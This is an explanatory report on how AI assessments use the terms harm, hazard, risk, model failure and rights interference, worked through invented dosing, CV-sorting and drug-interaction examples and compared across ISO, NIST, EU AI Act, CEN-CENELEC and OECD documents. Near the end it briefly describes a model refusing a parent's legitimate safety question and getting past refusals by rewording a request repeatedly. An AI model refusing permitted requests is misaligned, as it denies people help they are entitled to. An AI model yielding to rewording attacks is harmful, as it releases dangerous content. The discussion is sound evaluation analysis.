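# Harm, hazard, risk, model failure and rights in the assessment of AI systems

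## What the five terms mean

Assessing an AI system means finding out how it behaves, what injury or loss its use could cause, and whether that use respects the rights of the people it affects. Companies assess systems before they sell them, hospitals and public offices before they adopt them, and regulators and courts after something has gone wrong. Most of this work uses five terms: model failure, hazard, risk, harm, and interference with a right. Failure comes from software engineering. Hazard, risk and harm come from safety engineering, where people applied them to machinery and medical devices long before AI. Interference comes from human rights law.

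Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, noted that AI researchers often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, although safety and security engineers mean different things by them. The distinctions matter because each term calls for its own evidence. A failed test is good evidence of a model failure but weak evidence that anyone will be harmed. A clean test record is little evidence that a system won't injure people while working exactly as its designers specified, and no evidence that its owner obtained the data lawfully.

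### From a wrong output to an injury

One invented example illustrates all five terms. A hospital uses a tool that recommends drug doses for children. The company that developed the tool and put it on the market is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. A trained model in the tool extracts the child's weight from the ward's notes, and a formula multiplies the weight by the dose per kilogram. The dose of one drug is 10 milligrams per kilogram, so a child who weighs 8 kilograms should get 80 milligrams. But the scales on one ward record weight in hectograms (units of 100 grams), so this child's weight appears in the notes as "80". The model treats the figure as kilograms, and the tool recommends 800 milligrams, ten times the correct dose.

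The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, better known as Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it and confirmed the text in July 2025. Under Guide 51, harm covers injuries to people, damage to their health, and damage to property or the environment. In the example, the harm is the damage that 800 milligrams does to the child's kidneys. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", which here is the tool's capacity to recommend a tenfold dose. That capacity existed on the day the hospital installed the tool, before any child from the ward with the odd scales had needed the drug. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The child enters one when a nurse gives the 800 milligrams.

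The failure, the figure of 800 milligrams on the screen, comes between the hazard and the hazardous situation. Guide 51's term for such a moment is "hazardous event", meaning an event that can cause harm. The hazard exists before the failure triggers it, but an assessor usually learns of the failure first. A tester sees one wrong dose and infers that the system has a standing capacity to produce more.

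A hazard can injure only someone who is exposed to it. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) takes this chain of hazard, exposure and injury from ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery safety. It counts a person as exposed when "spatial, temporal, or causal conditions" put that person within the hazard's reach. The spatial condition matters most for a hot surface, while the causal condition usually matters most for software. For example, a child who never goes near a server can still be exposed to its dosing error through a nurse who trusts the screen.

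More than one thing in a chain of events can meet the definition of a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, gives the example of a patient harmed because a software bug made a program display the wrong medication. The bug, the display and the medication are all potential sources of harm, and companies can argue at length over which one to record as the hazard. One remedy is to reserve "hazard" for the last cause before the hazardous situation. In the tenfold-dose example, the hazard would then be the dose itself, and the tool's capacity to recommend it would be an earlier cause. For AI systems there is a decent case for placing the hazard earlier, at the tool, because the provider can change the tool and an assessor can examine it before anyone prescribes anything. Either choice works if everyone in the assessment keeps to it.

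A separate column for the sequence of events also helps. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), which covers machine learning but not large language models or generative AI, has an annex with 15 rows of examples. According to NSF, a testing and certification organisation, the table sets out hazards, foreseeable sequences of events, hazardous situations and harms. Assessors can list a misread unit or a wrong display under the sequence of events without having to decide whether it is a hazard.

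Risk is an estimate about this whole chain. ISO/IEC define it as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. In their definition, the probability depends on exposure, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. As an invented example, suppose the tool recommends a tenfold dose for one child in 200. Staff overlook one such recommendation in ten, so one child in 2,000 receives the dose. Prompt treatment prevents kidney damage in three out of four of these children, so the probability of kidney damage is one in 8,000. The risk combines that probability with a judgement of how severe kidney damage is in a small child. If the hospital then has a pharmacist check every recommendation, and staff now overlook only one tenfold dose in 100, the probability falls to one in 80,000. The risk that remains after such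 a safeguard is the residual risk. The hazard is unchanged, because the tool can still recommend 800 milligrams.

Strictly, severity is a property of the harm, but some authors apply it to the hazard as shorthand. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* grades each hazard on five levels from negligible to critical. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the Office for Product Safety & Standards, the British product-safety regulator, refers to the "level" of a hazard, which depends on how bad the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Neither grade includes probability, so a hazard with the top grade may carry a small risk.

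These meanings are largely unchanged when applied to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the same definitions of hazard and risk for safety cases, the structured arguments with which developers try to show that an advanced AI system is safe enough. What counts as harm is less settled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm, while the Office for Product Safety & Standards uses a much broader definition that includes economic loss and even the failure to deliver a benefit. Risk is also sometimes defined as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), the final draft of the guidance on machine learning, distinguishes this definition from the one used in healthcare.

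However the terms are defined, harm has already happened, while risk concerns what may happen. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, says that general-purpose AI systems "are already causing real-world harm" and that advances in their abilities may bring further risks "that have not yet materialized". Both quotations come from a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

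### Error, fault and failure

Software engineers have three words for what goes wrong inside and at the edge of a program. The standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), defines an error as a "human action that produces an incorrect result". In the example, somebody on the provider's team assumed that every hospital weighs children in kilograms and collected training notes to match. A fault is an "incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program", and the dosing tool's fault is that its model cannot recognise hectograms. A failure is "an externally visible deviation from the system's specification". The nurse sees one when 800 milligrams appears on the screen. (IEEE, the engineers' institute that publishes the vocabulary jointly with ISO and IEC, has a revision in draft.)

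The same entry also defines "error" as an erroneous state of the system and as the difference between a computed value and the correct one. The weight of 80 kilograms that the tool holds in memory is therefore an error that comes after the fault, while the developer's mistaken assumption is an error that came before it. The "error rate" in a model's test report is nearly always the rate of wrong outputs, which are closer to what the vocabulary calls failures.

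A fault in a trained model may lie outside its code. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists flawed algorithms, model design and poor data, whether in training or in use, among the possible faults. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of machine learning under the safety standard for cars, treats faults in the training set as specific to machine learning, but finds that they cause the same kind of failure as faults in most software, namely an incorrect output for some input. That description seems right for the dosing tool, because anyone with a calculator can work out the correct output. It is harder to apply to a tool that writes discharge letters, because someone must first decide what counts as an incorrect letter.

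A fault can also sit in a system for a long time without effect. Electropedia's *software failure* (2015), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, describes such a failure as the manifestation of a dormant fault, which will recur until somebody removes the fault. The dosing tool could run for a year without trouble and then fail for every child from the ward with the hectogram scales. A model that picks its words partly at random may misread the same note only some of the time. Counting failures is therefore a poor way to count faults. ISO/IEC/IEEE point out that testing might miss some faults and that one fault can cause failures that look different. For a drug with a fixed maximum dose, for example, the same misread unit might make the tool refuse to recommend anything.

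Specifications can also contain faults. If the provider had specified that the tool must treat every weight as kilograms, the 800-milligram dose would comply, and a tester who checked outputs against the specification would report no failure, even though the child would be in the same danger. Whether an output is a failure depends on which requirement the assessor uses, the provider's specification or the hospital's need for a correct dose, so a test report should name the requirement.

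### Where the chain breaks

No link in the chain guarantees the next, and an injury does not prove that every earlier link was there.

A failure does not always indicate a hazard. Every child on the ward gets the same amount of a certain mouthwash, whatever the child's weight. If the tool misreads the unit of a child's weight and prints "80 kg" on the summary, it still recommends the right amount. The printed weight violates the specification, but the error cannot cause an injury from the mouthwash. Whether the error is a hazard depends on the setting, because it could cause harm if a doctor copied the weight into a calculation for another drug. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* uses "hazards" for failures that may cause harm, which fits this case. As a general definition it is too narrow, because a system that works as specified can also be hazardous.

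A hazard can exist without reaching anyone. The hospital may run the tool only on a test computer with copies of old records, so no child receives the tenfold doses it recommends. Or the tool may be live, but a pharmacist may catch the 800 milligrams before the nurse draws up the syringe. In both cases the tool has failed and a hazard exists, but no child has entered a hazardous situation. Even a child who receives the dose may escape injury if staff notice in time.

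Software testers are most likely to miss cases where a system causes harm without failing. Suppose the tool reads the child's weight correctly and recommends 80 milligrams, but the child is allergic to the drug and has a severe reaction. The tool met its specification, because the provider never specified an allergy check. Khlaaf argues that safety work properly starts with the harm a system can do while it meets its specification, and gives the example of an automated car. The car is required to take the correct lane for a turn. Under a separate safety requirement, it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that met only the lane requirement could change lanes as specified and cause a collision.

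The tool's output met its specification, so no number of tests against that specification would have found the problem. An engineer could fairly say that the specification was faulty from the start because it lacked an allergy check. In that sense something did go wrong before the injury, and tracing the fault to the specification identifies who should have acted.

### A right has a holder and a duty-bearer

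A right is a person's entitlement that others have a duty to respect, whereas everything in the chain concerns injury or loss. International law speaks of human rights, which the United Nations' *What Are Human Rights?* describes as inherent to all human beings, and EU law speaks of fundamental rights. Each right has a holder and at least one duty-bearer. According to the University of Michigan, the holders are individual human beings and the principal duty-bearers are governments. The Asia Pacific Forum, a network of national human rights institutions, also counts businesses as duty-bearers, which matters for AI because private companies build most of the systems. According to Harvard School of Public Health (2016), legal procedures enforce rights by holding duty-bearers accountable and offering redress to alleged victims.

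In another version of the example, the tool reads the 8-kilogram child's weight correctly and recommends the correct dose of 80 milligrams. The nurse gives it, and the child recovers. Meanwhile, the hospital has sent the child's full medical record to the provider, which has used it without a legal basis to train an unrelated product. An assessor who looks only for harm in Guide 51's sense will find nothing to report, but the hospital and the provider have infringed the child's rights to privacy and to the protection of personal data. The child holds these rights, and the hospital and the provider had the duty to respect them. Some standards would count the infringement as a harm in itself, but an assessor using them would still need to establish who owed what to whom, which an estimate of probability and severity does not show.

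In law, an interference with a right is any act that limits a person's exercise of it, and a violation is an interference that the law does not justify. The hospital interferes with the child's privacy when it lets the tool open the child's record to find the weight, but the law will ordinarily justify this because treatment requires it and staff look at no more than they need. The provider's use of the record for another product has no such justification and is a violation. Courts generally ask whether an interference had a basis in law, served a legitimate aim and went no further than necessary. For a few rights, such as freedom from torture, no interference can be justified.

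Human rights bodies word this point differently. The Asia Pacific Forum describes the state's duty to respect economic and social rights as a duty to refrain from interfering, which can sound as though every interference were a breach. Amnesty International (2023) words part of the same duty more narrowly, as a ban on interfering "arbitrarily or unreasonably", for example by arbitrarily closing a schooling arrangement. "Violation" can also cover more than unjustified interference. States have duties to respect, protect and fulfil economic and social rights, and the Asia Pacific Forum counts a failure to meet any of these duties as a violation, so a government can commit one by doing nothing.

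Harm can also occur without a violation of rights. The child with the unrecorded allergy was gravely injured, but if the hospital and the provider took the care that the law required, perhaps nobody violated the child's rights.

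## Choosing a definition of risk and harm

Guide 51's definitions suit a dosing tool, because the worst it can do is injure a child. Many AI systems injure nobody but help to decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. The main documents on AI risk differ on what an assessor of such a system should count. Two assessors who agree on every fact can therefore report different risks, one low and one high, if they use definitions from different documents.

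One family of definitions comes from the management of organisations. ISO 31000, a guideline for organisations of any kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Three AI standards build on this idea. ISO/IEC 23894, whose European edition is *Information technology* (2024) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives guidance on managing AI risk and takes its terms from ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also borrows from ISO 31000.

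The other family of definitions comes from product safety. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk in Article 3(2) as the probability of harm combined with its severity. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 18228) meant to help companies comply with the Act, uses the same two components.

A third approach comes from the field of responsible business conduct. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses it in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (2026).

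### A tool that rejects qualified applicants

Here is an invented case to try the definitions on. A supermarket chain builds a tool that sorts CVs and uses it for its own recruitment, which makes the chain both provider and deployer. Each year 10,000 people apply for 200 posts, and 2,000 of them are qualified. The chain's recruiters used to read every CV and wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in five, whatever the applicant's age. The tool makes fewer mistakes overall. But it learned from the CVs of past staff, most of them young, and most of its mistakes affect older applicants.

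| Qualified applicants | Number | Wrongly rejected by recruiters | Wrongly rejected by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 or over | 400 | 80 (20%) | 180 (45%) |
| Under 50 | 1,600 | 320 (20%) | 120 (7.5%) |
| All | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 300 (15%) |

The tool saves the chain €400,000 a year in recruiters' time. It lets through 1,700 qualified people for 200 posts, so the shops are as well staffed as before. The chain's lawyers put the chance of a successful discrimination claim at one in ten each year, and the cost of losing one at €200,000.

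The documents differ on three points that matter for this case: whether a risk can be positive, who bears it, and whether harm includes interference with rights.

| Document | What "risk" means | Can it be positive? | Who bears it? | Do rights count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, and ISO/IEC 23894 in the CEN-CENELEC edition | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Yes | The organisation | Only if the organisation's objectives include them |
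| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effect of uncertainty | Yes | The organisation, which must also assess consequences for people and society | Through that second assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Deals mainly with "impacts" rather than risk | Yes, impacts include benefits | Individuals, groups and society | As one kind of impact |
| NIST framework | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences | Yes | People, organisations and ecosystems | Yes |
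| EU AI Act, Article 3(2) | Probability of harm combined with its severity | No | People and public interests | Yes, according to a recital |
| prEN 18228, the CEN-CENELEC draft | Probability of harm combined with its severity | No | People whom the system affects | Yes, in the definition of harm |
| OECD guidance | Likelihood of adverse impacts; severity helps to set priorities | No | People, the environment and society | Yes |

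### Risks that are good news

In everyday English a risk is always bad. ISO 31000 also counts good outcomes, because an uncertain event can leave an organisation better or worse off than it planned. ISO/IEC 23894 warns in a note that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, some covering deviations in both directions and others only bad outcomes, and that this often confuses people who try to apply them.

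Suppose the chain's objective is to fill 200 posts with competent staff at a lower cost. The expected loss from discrimination claims is one tenth of €200,000, or €20,000 a year. The tool saves €400,000, so the chain is €380,000 better off on average. An assessor using ISO 31000 could record the claim as a small threat and the saving as a large opportunity. The definition allows but does not require subtracting one from the other, and a summary for the board may well show only the net figure.

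The NIST framework allows the same treatment. As the OECD summarises it, the consequences of an AI system can be positive, negative or both, and can produce opportunities as well as threats.

There is a good argument for counting gains, because rejecting the tool would also have consequences. The recruiters turned away 400 qualified people a year and the tool turns away 300, so an assessor who listed only the tool's wrongful rejections would miss that the old process was worse on average. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests that an organisation replacing an existing system with AI can compare the two, including what the CEN-CENELEC text calls "risk transfers".

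The same comparison also shows that offsetting is flawed, because a single net score hides the transfer of risk from one group to another. The tool wrongly rejects 200 fewer younger applicants than the recruiters do, and 100 more older ones. That is a net reduction of 100 wrongful rejections, but a qualified 58-year-old's chance of being wrongly rejected has risen from 20% to 45%.

Under the AI Act's definition, gains such as the €400,000 saving don't reduce a risk, because only harm enters the calculation. The chain can still cite the saving, or the better average, when it argues that the tool is worth using, but it has to make that argument openly, and a regulator can disagree with it.

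### The organisation's risk and the applicant's risk

The choice of who bears the risk changes the score most. Suppose the chain rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, a common but crude method. In the chain's own risk register, the list where it records such scores, the bad outcome is the discrimination claim. A one-in-ten chance rates 2 for likelihood, and a €200,000 loss rates 2 for severity in a business of this size. The score is therefore 4 out of 25, a low risk.

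For the applicants, the bad outcome is that the tool rejects a qualified person because of a pattern linked to age. This is almost certain to happen every year, so the likelihood is 5. An assessor might rate the severity at 4, because a rejected applicant can lose their livelihood and the tool repeats the unfair treatment with every application. The risk score is then 20 out of 25, which is high. The tool, the error rates and the scoring method are the same in both calculations.

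| | Risk to the chain | Risk to older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | The chain loses a discrimination claim | The tool rejects a qualified person because of age-linked patterns |
| Likelihood (1–5) | 2 | 5 |
| Severity (1–5) | 2 | 4 |
| Score (out of 25) | 4, low | 20, high |

The two scores also respond to different remedies. If the chain buys insurance that pays most of any claim, the severity of its own loss falls to 1 and its score halves to 2, but the applicants' score remains 20. According to the OECD glossary, the NIST framework lists transferring a risk among the possible responses, along with mitigating, avoiding and accepting it. Transfer is a sensible response to an organisation's financial risk, but it does nothing to reduce the applicants' risk. An assessor who has mixed the two kinds of risk in one list may record the insurance as a safeguard. Conversely, a fix that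 lowers the error rate for older applicants to 7.5% may cost far more than the €20,000 a year that the chain expects to lose in claims, so it looks like a waste of money on the chain's own register.

ISO's AI standards do take the applicants into account. ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to talk to outside groups about harms and benefits and to watch for effects on privacy, fairness and human rights. Its annex of common objectives includes fairness. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals and societies, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. An assessor following ISO/IEC 42005 would describe the tool's wrongful rejection of 180 older applicants as a harmful impact, and the fall in wrongful rejections among younger people as a beneficial one.

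Under ISO 31000, however, the organisation decides how much such findings matter, because it sets the objectives. The risk stays low if the chain keeps only the objective of cheap and competent recruitment. It becomes high if the chain adds the objective "treat applicants of every age equally", because a wrongful rejection rate of 45% for one group and 7.5% for the other is then a serious failure. ISO/IEC 23894 leaves the overall appetite for risk to the organisation's governing body. A reader who sees "low risk, assessed under ISO 31000" therefore needs to ask which objectives the assessor used.

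NIST's framework divides potential harms into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Its examples of harm to people include damage to civil liberties, rights and economic opportunity. An assessment of the hiring tool would have one entry for the applicants and another for the chain, and could list the saving as an opportunity. Using both entries is more complete than using either score alone, provided that they stay separate. The framework does not set how much risk is tolerable, so the chain could follow it and still give more weight to its own entry.

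The scope of the draft European standard states that the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", so the chain's legal costs, reputation and savings fall outside it. The scope seems to have changed late in the drafting. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run a newsletter on the committee's work, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In February 2026 it described the draft as covering risks with potential impacts on organisations and markets as well as on individuals, and added that a revised scope was awaiting approval.

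The OECD guidance also focuses on the applicants' loss. It takes what the OECD calls an "outward-facing approach to risk", defining risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society. Its definition differs from the EU's in how far it follows the supply chain. An enterprise has to consider impacts that it causes or contributes to, and those linked directly to it through its business relationships. If a hotel group hired staff through an agency that used the supermarket's tool, the group would have to include the wrongful rejections in its own assessment, even though it neither built nor ran the tool. Under the guidance, it should also use whatever influence it had over the agency. An enterprise that has caused or contributed to an impact should also provide a remedy or help to provide one. For the supermarket, this might mean reconsidering the applicants its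 tool had rejected.

### Interference with a right as a kind of harm

Under Guide 51's definition, the hiring tool causes no harm, because rejecting a CV does not damage anyone's health or property. An assessor who uses a machinery-safety template for a recruitment system will therefore find no harm and conclude that there is no risk.

The AI Act covers more than this, but it leaves the meaning of harm unclear. Article 3 defines risk in terms of harm without defining harm. Readers usually rely on recital 5, in the Act's introductory text, which refers to harm to public interests and to fundamental rights protected by EU law. The OECD reads the Act in this way, and notes that such harm may be material or immaterial, and physical, psychological, societal or economic. On that reading, the applicants suffer economic harm when they lose a job they would have got, and harm to a fundamental right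 when the tool discriminates against them by age. But recital 5 does not give providers a firm definition, because recitals help courts interpret a law and do not themselves impose duties.

The draft standard defines harm, and a companion draft on the records that AI systems should keep, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), reproduces the definition. Harm means injury or damage to the health of one or more people, or "interference with fundamental rights". This wider meaning of harm also widens the meaning of "hazard". The tendency of the chain's tool to mark down older people's CVs is therefore a hazard from the day the chain switches it on.

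For the hiring tool, the number of people harmed depends on whether the assessor counts lost jobs or interferences with rights. If the tool had treated older applicants as it treats younger ones, it would have wrongly rejected 7.5% of them, or 30 people. It wrongly rejected 180, so 150 of these rejections are due to the difference in treatment. With 200 posts for 2,000 qualified people, roughly one in ten of the 150 would have got a job. The assessor would therefore find about 15 people harmed each year when counting lost jobs, but 150 when counting discrimination, because the right not to suffer discrimination protects an applicant's fair chance as well as the job itself.

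Under a note to the definition, an interference counts even if it is intangible or the person is unaware of it, which strengthens the case for the larger number. Rejected applicants rarely learn why a company turned them down, and few of the 150 would complain. Under the draft, a lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that the tool did no harm.

The CEN-CENELEC draft defines harm more narrowly than Guide 51 in one respect. Damage to property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid, counts as harm only when it can lead to damage to someone's health or to interference with rights. Under this definition, a warehouse robot that crushes a pallet of televisions does no harm if nobody could have been hurt. The draft is inconsistent on this point, because it also copies the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm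 to property, but refers the reader to the narrower definition for the meaning of "harm".

The draft standard uses the word "interference" rather than "violation", so read literally it would count even a justified interference as harm. The dosing tool would then harm a child whenever it opened the child's record, though no court would object. In practice, a provider has to list such interferences before deciding whether they are acceptable. That order seems reasonable, because a provider that could leave out every interference it believed to be lawful would be judging its own case. People disagree about whether an interference can sensibly be scored as if it were an injury.

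A provider that adopts every definition in the draft must still decide how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for this but does not specify a level. Suppose the chain retrains its tool and the applicants' score falls from 20 to 8. The chain would accept the remaining risk if its limit were 10 but not if it were 6, even with the same definition and facts.

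### "High-risk" as a legal class

The AI Act also uses the word "risk" in ways that Article 3(2) does not explain. Whether a hiring tool is "high-risk" depends mostly on what the tool is for, rather than on a calculated level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, alongside systems that score exams and systems that decide who gets credit. The chain's tool would be high-risk even if an assessor had scored its risk at 4 out of 25, and even if the chain had removed the difference between age groups entirely. A low score would show only that the provider had managed the risk well.

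A tool is in the legal high-risk class because legislators judged that this kind of use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The class doesn't measure how often a particular tool goes wrong, so it isn't evidence that the tool is dangerous. A buyer comparing two recruitment tools in this class therefore needs their error rates for different groups of applicants.

The phrase "AI system presenting a risk" has a narrower legal meaning. The CEN-CENELEC draft on record-keeping takes its definition from the EU's general rules on checking products already on the market. The definition covers a product that could damage health, safety or other public interests "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable", so it applies only when the risk is judged too great. An engineer who writes in a report that a system "presents a risk", meaning only that its risk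 is above zero, may be using the term that market authorities use for an unacceptable product.

### The draft standard and the high-risk rules in December 2026

The AI Act's definition of risk has applied since 2 February 2025, but the duty to manage that risk has not yet begun. The rules for high-risk systems, including the Article 9 requirement to run a risk management system, were due to take effect for most uses on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and adopted on 8 July, postponed them.

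| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament and Council gave late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as two of the main reasons. Standards matter because if a provider follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its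 research service updated in October 2026.

The exemption that comes with the delay may matter more than the delay itself. A high-risk system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If the supermarket chain puts its tool into service in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, Article 9 will not apply to the tool. A company that has placed one unit of its recruitment software on the market before the new date can keep selling identical copies afterwards under the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' tools have no final deadline. The exemption does not affect other laws, so the chain would still have to follow the rules on age discrimination and personal data.

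By December 2026, the AI standard that defines harm had not completed the whole process, and only EN 18286, on quality management for providers, had done so. CEN-CENELEC announced the publication of EN 18286 on 31 July. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering news site Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing in the Official Journal on 19 October. The European Parliament's researchers described the other standards as still under development.

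prEN 18228 is among the rest. Its drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, and the public text dates from May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* gives the end of July 2026 as the close of the public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. The same page describes conformity with the standard as something that every high-risk system will need to demonstrate. That goes too far, since the Act requires providers to comply with Article 9 and lets them show it by other means. For now the draft gives no presumption of compliance to anyone. Its cover warns that the text may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard.

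The definition of harm in prEN 18228 could become final without much further debate. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure under which a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the usual formal vote. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version of the standard. If prEN 18228 takes this route, an objection to counting lawful interferences as harm would not change the first edition.

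If prEN 18228 fails its enquiry, the quality management standard offers a rough guide to the timing. The draft of that standard failed in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported, but it was published six months later and appeared in the Official Journal three months after that. At the same pace, prEN 18228 would reach the Official Journal around the end of April 2027, seven months before the rules for recruitment tools begin. Given two missed deadlines, a provider would be unwise to count on that date.

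Few outsiders can follow this work closely because the committee's unfinished projects are confidential. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request is understandable because a technical committee is deciding what counts as harm to a fundamental right.

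### Which definition to use

The choice depends on who will rely on the assessment. A board deciding whether to pay for a recruitment tool can reasonably use ISO 31000's definition, because the board needs to see savings, costs and legal threats together. A regulator or a works council (the body that represents employees in many European companies) needs to know what happens to applicants, so the right definition for them is the EU's or the OECD's.

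ETUC noted in February that the European committee doesn't intend ISO/IEC 42001 to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gains no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements.

A provider preparing a recruitment tool for the EU market in December 2026 can already use the definition of risk in Article 3(2), which is law. prEN 18228 has the most precise definition of harm available, and it is worth adopting if the assessment names the May 2026 draft and somebody checks the definition against the final version. The chain's legal and financial risks belong in a separate register with a separate score. If both scores must appear on one page, each column heading should state whose loss the column measures, so that nobody adds or averages the 4 and the 20.

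## Testing the model: when a failure causes harm and when it does not

After deciding what counts as harm, assessors usually test the model on cases with known answers and count its failures. How much harm those failures cause depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people use it, who checks its outputs and what happens to someone who receives a wrong one.

### What three common scores measure

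The error rate is the share of test cases in which the output was wrong. Suppose a hospital group buys a tool that warns doctors when two drugs on a prescription are dangerous together. In the provider's test, the tool missed 5% of the dangerous pairs. If the test was large enough, the tool will miss about one in 20 dangerous pairs like those in the test. The result is weaker evidence about the group's own prescriptions, because its patients may be older and take more drugs at once.

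Khlaaf recommends that assessors first write down the conditions in which a system should work, which engineers of automated cars call its operational design domain. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets. For a general-purpose model, Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

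Errors can also be concentrated in particular cases, which an average does not show. Khlaaf points out that hardware often fails at random, so engineers can measure how long a part lasts, whereas software fails systematically, from causes that only a design change will remove. The drug tool might recognise every dangerous pair except those in which a doctor has used a certain brand name. If one dangerous prescription in 20 contains that name, the tool misses 5% of dangerous prescriptions overall, but all of those written by a doctor who always uses the name.

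A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a score such as the error rate. The supermarket's hiring tool wrongly rejected 45% of qualified older applicants and 7.5% of younger ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. The gap shows that the tool treats the groups differently, but it doesn't measure how well the tool treats either group. The chain could close the gap by raising the younger group's rate to 45%, but the tool would then wrongly reject 900 qualified people a year instead of 300. An assessor therefore needs each group's error rate and size, and a rough idea of how much a wrong output harms a person. The same gap in a tool that suggests music would do little harm, since most people would only hear a few songs they found dull.

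The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety evaluation as assessing how far a system is capable of producing harmful outputs, such as hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of such requests. If each attempt has an independent one in 100 chance of success, someone who rewords the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether the answer harms anyone depends on whether it is correct and whether the person could have found it in a library. Refusals can also cause harm that a test made up only of harmful requests will not detect, for example when a model turns away a parent who asks how many tablets would poison a toddler.

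Developers often call this kind of probing "red teaming". Khlaaf objects to the name because in cybersecurity a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. Probing a language model for bad outputs and then updating it is closer to what engineers call stress testing. A buyer who reads that a model was red teamed may wrongly believe that someone tested how the provider responds to an attack.

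### From missed warnings to injured patients

Suppose the hospital group's doctors write 10,000 prescriptions a year that contain a dangerous pair of drugs. The tool misses 5% of them, or 500. Pharmacists check every prescription and catch 80% of the misses, so 100 patients take both drugs. A tenth of these patients are injured, which makes 10 people. The calculation multiplies the number of cases by the miss rate, the share of misses that staff overlook and the share of those that lead to injury:

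10,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 10

The next table varies the model and the check and leaves everything else the same.

| Tool's miss rate | Pharmacists' check | Missed by the tool | Reach a patient | Patients injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Catches 80% | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | None | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| 2% | None | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| 2% | Catches 80% | 200 | 40 | 4 |

A hospital manager might well buy the better model and drop the pharmacists' check, since their time may be the biggest saving. Test reports would then show 60% fewer failures, while the number of injured patients doubled from 10 to 20. Without the pharmacists, a new model would have to miss no more than 1% of dangerous pairs to keep injuries at the original 10.

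Keeping the check is safer, but the figure of 4 injuries in the last row is correct only if the pharmacists stay as alert as before. If they come to trust the better tool and catch only half of its misses, 100 patients again take both drugs and 10 are injured. The figure also depends on the pharmacists being as good at spotting the new tool's misses as the old one's. If the provider built the tool from the same reference book that the pharmacists use, the tool and the pharmacists will both miss any pair that the book omits.

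The share of misses that cause injury can also change. A better model may have learned all the common pairs but still miss the rare, more dangerous ones. If one in four of its uncaught misses injured a patient, the number of injuries in the last row would rise from 4 to 10.

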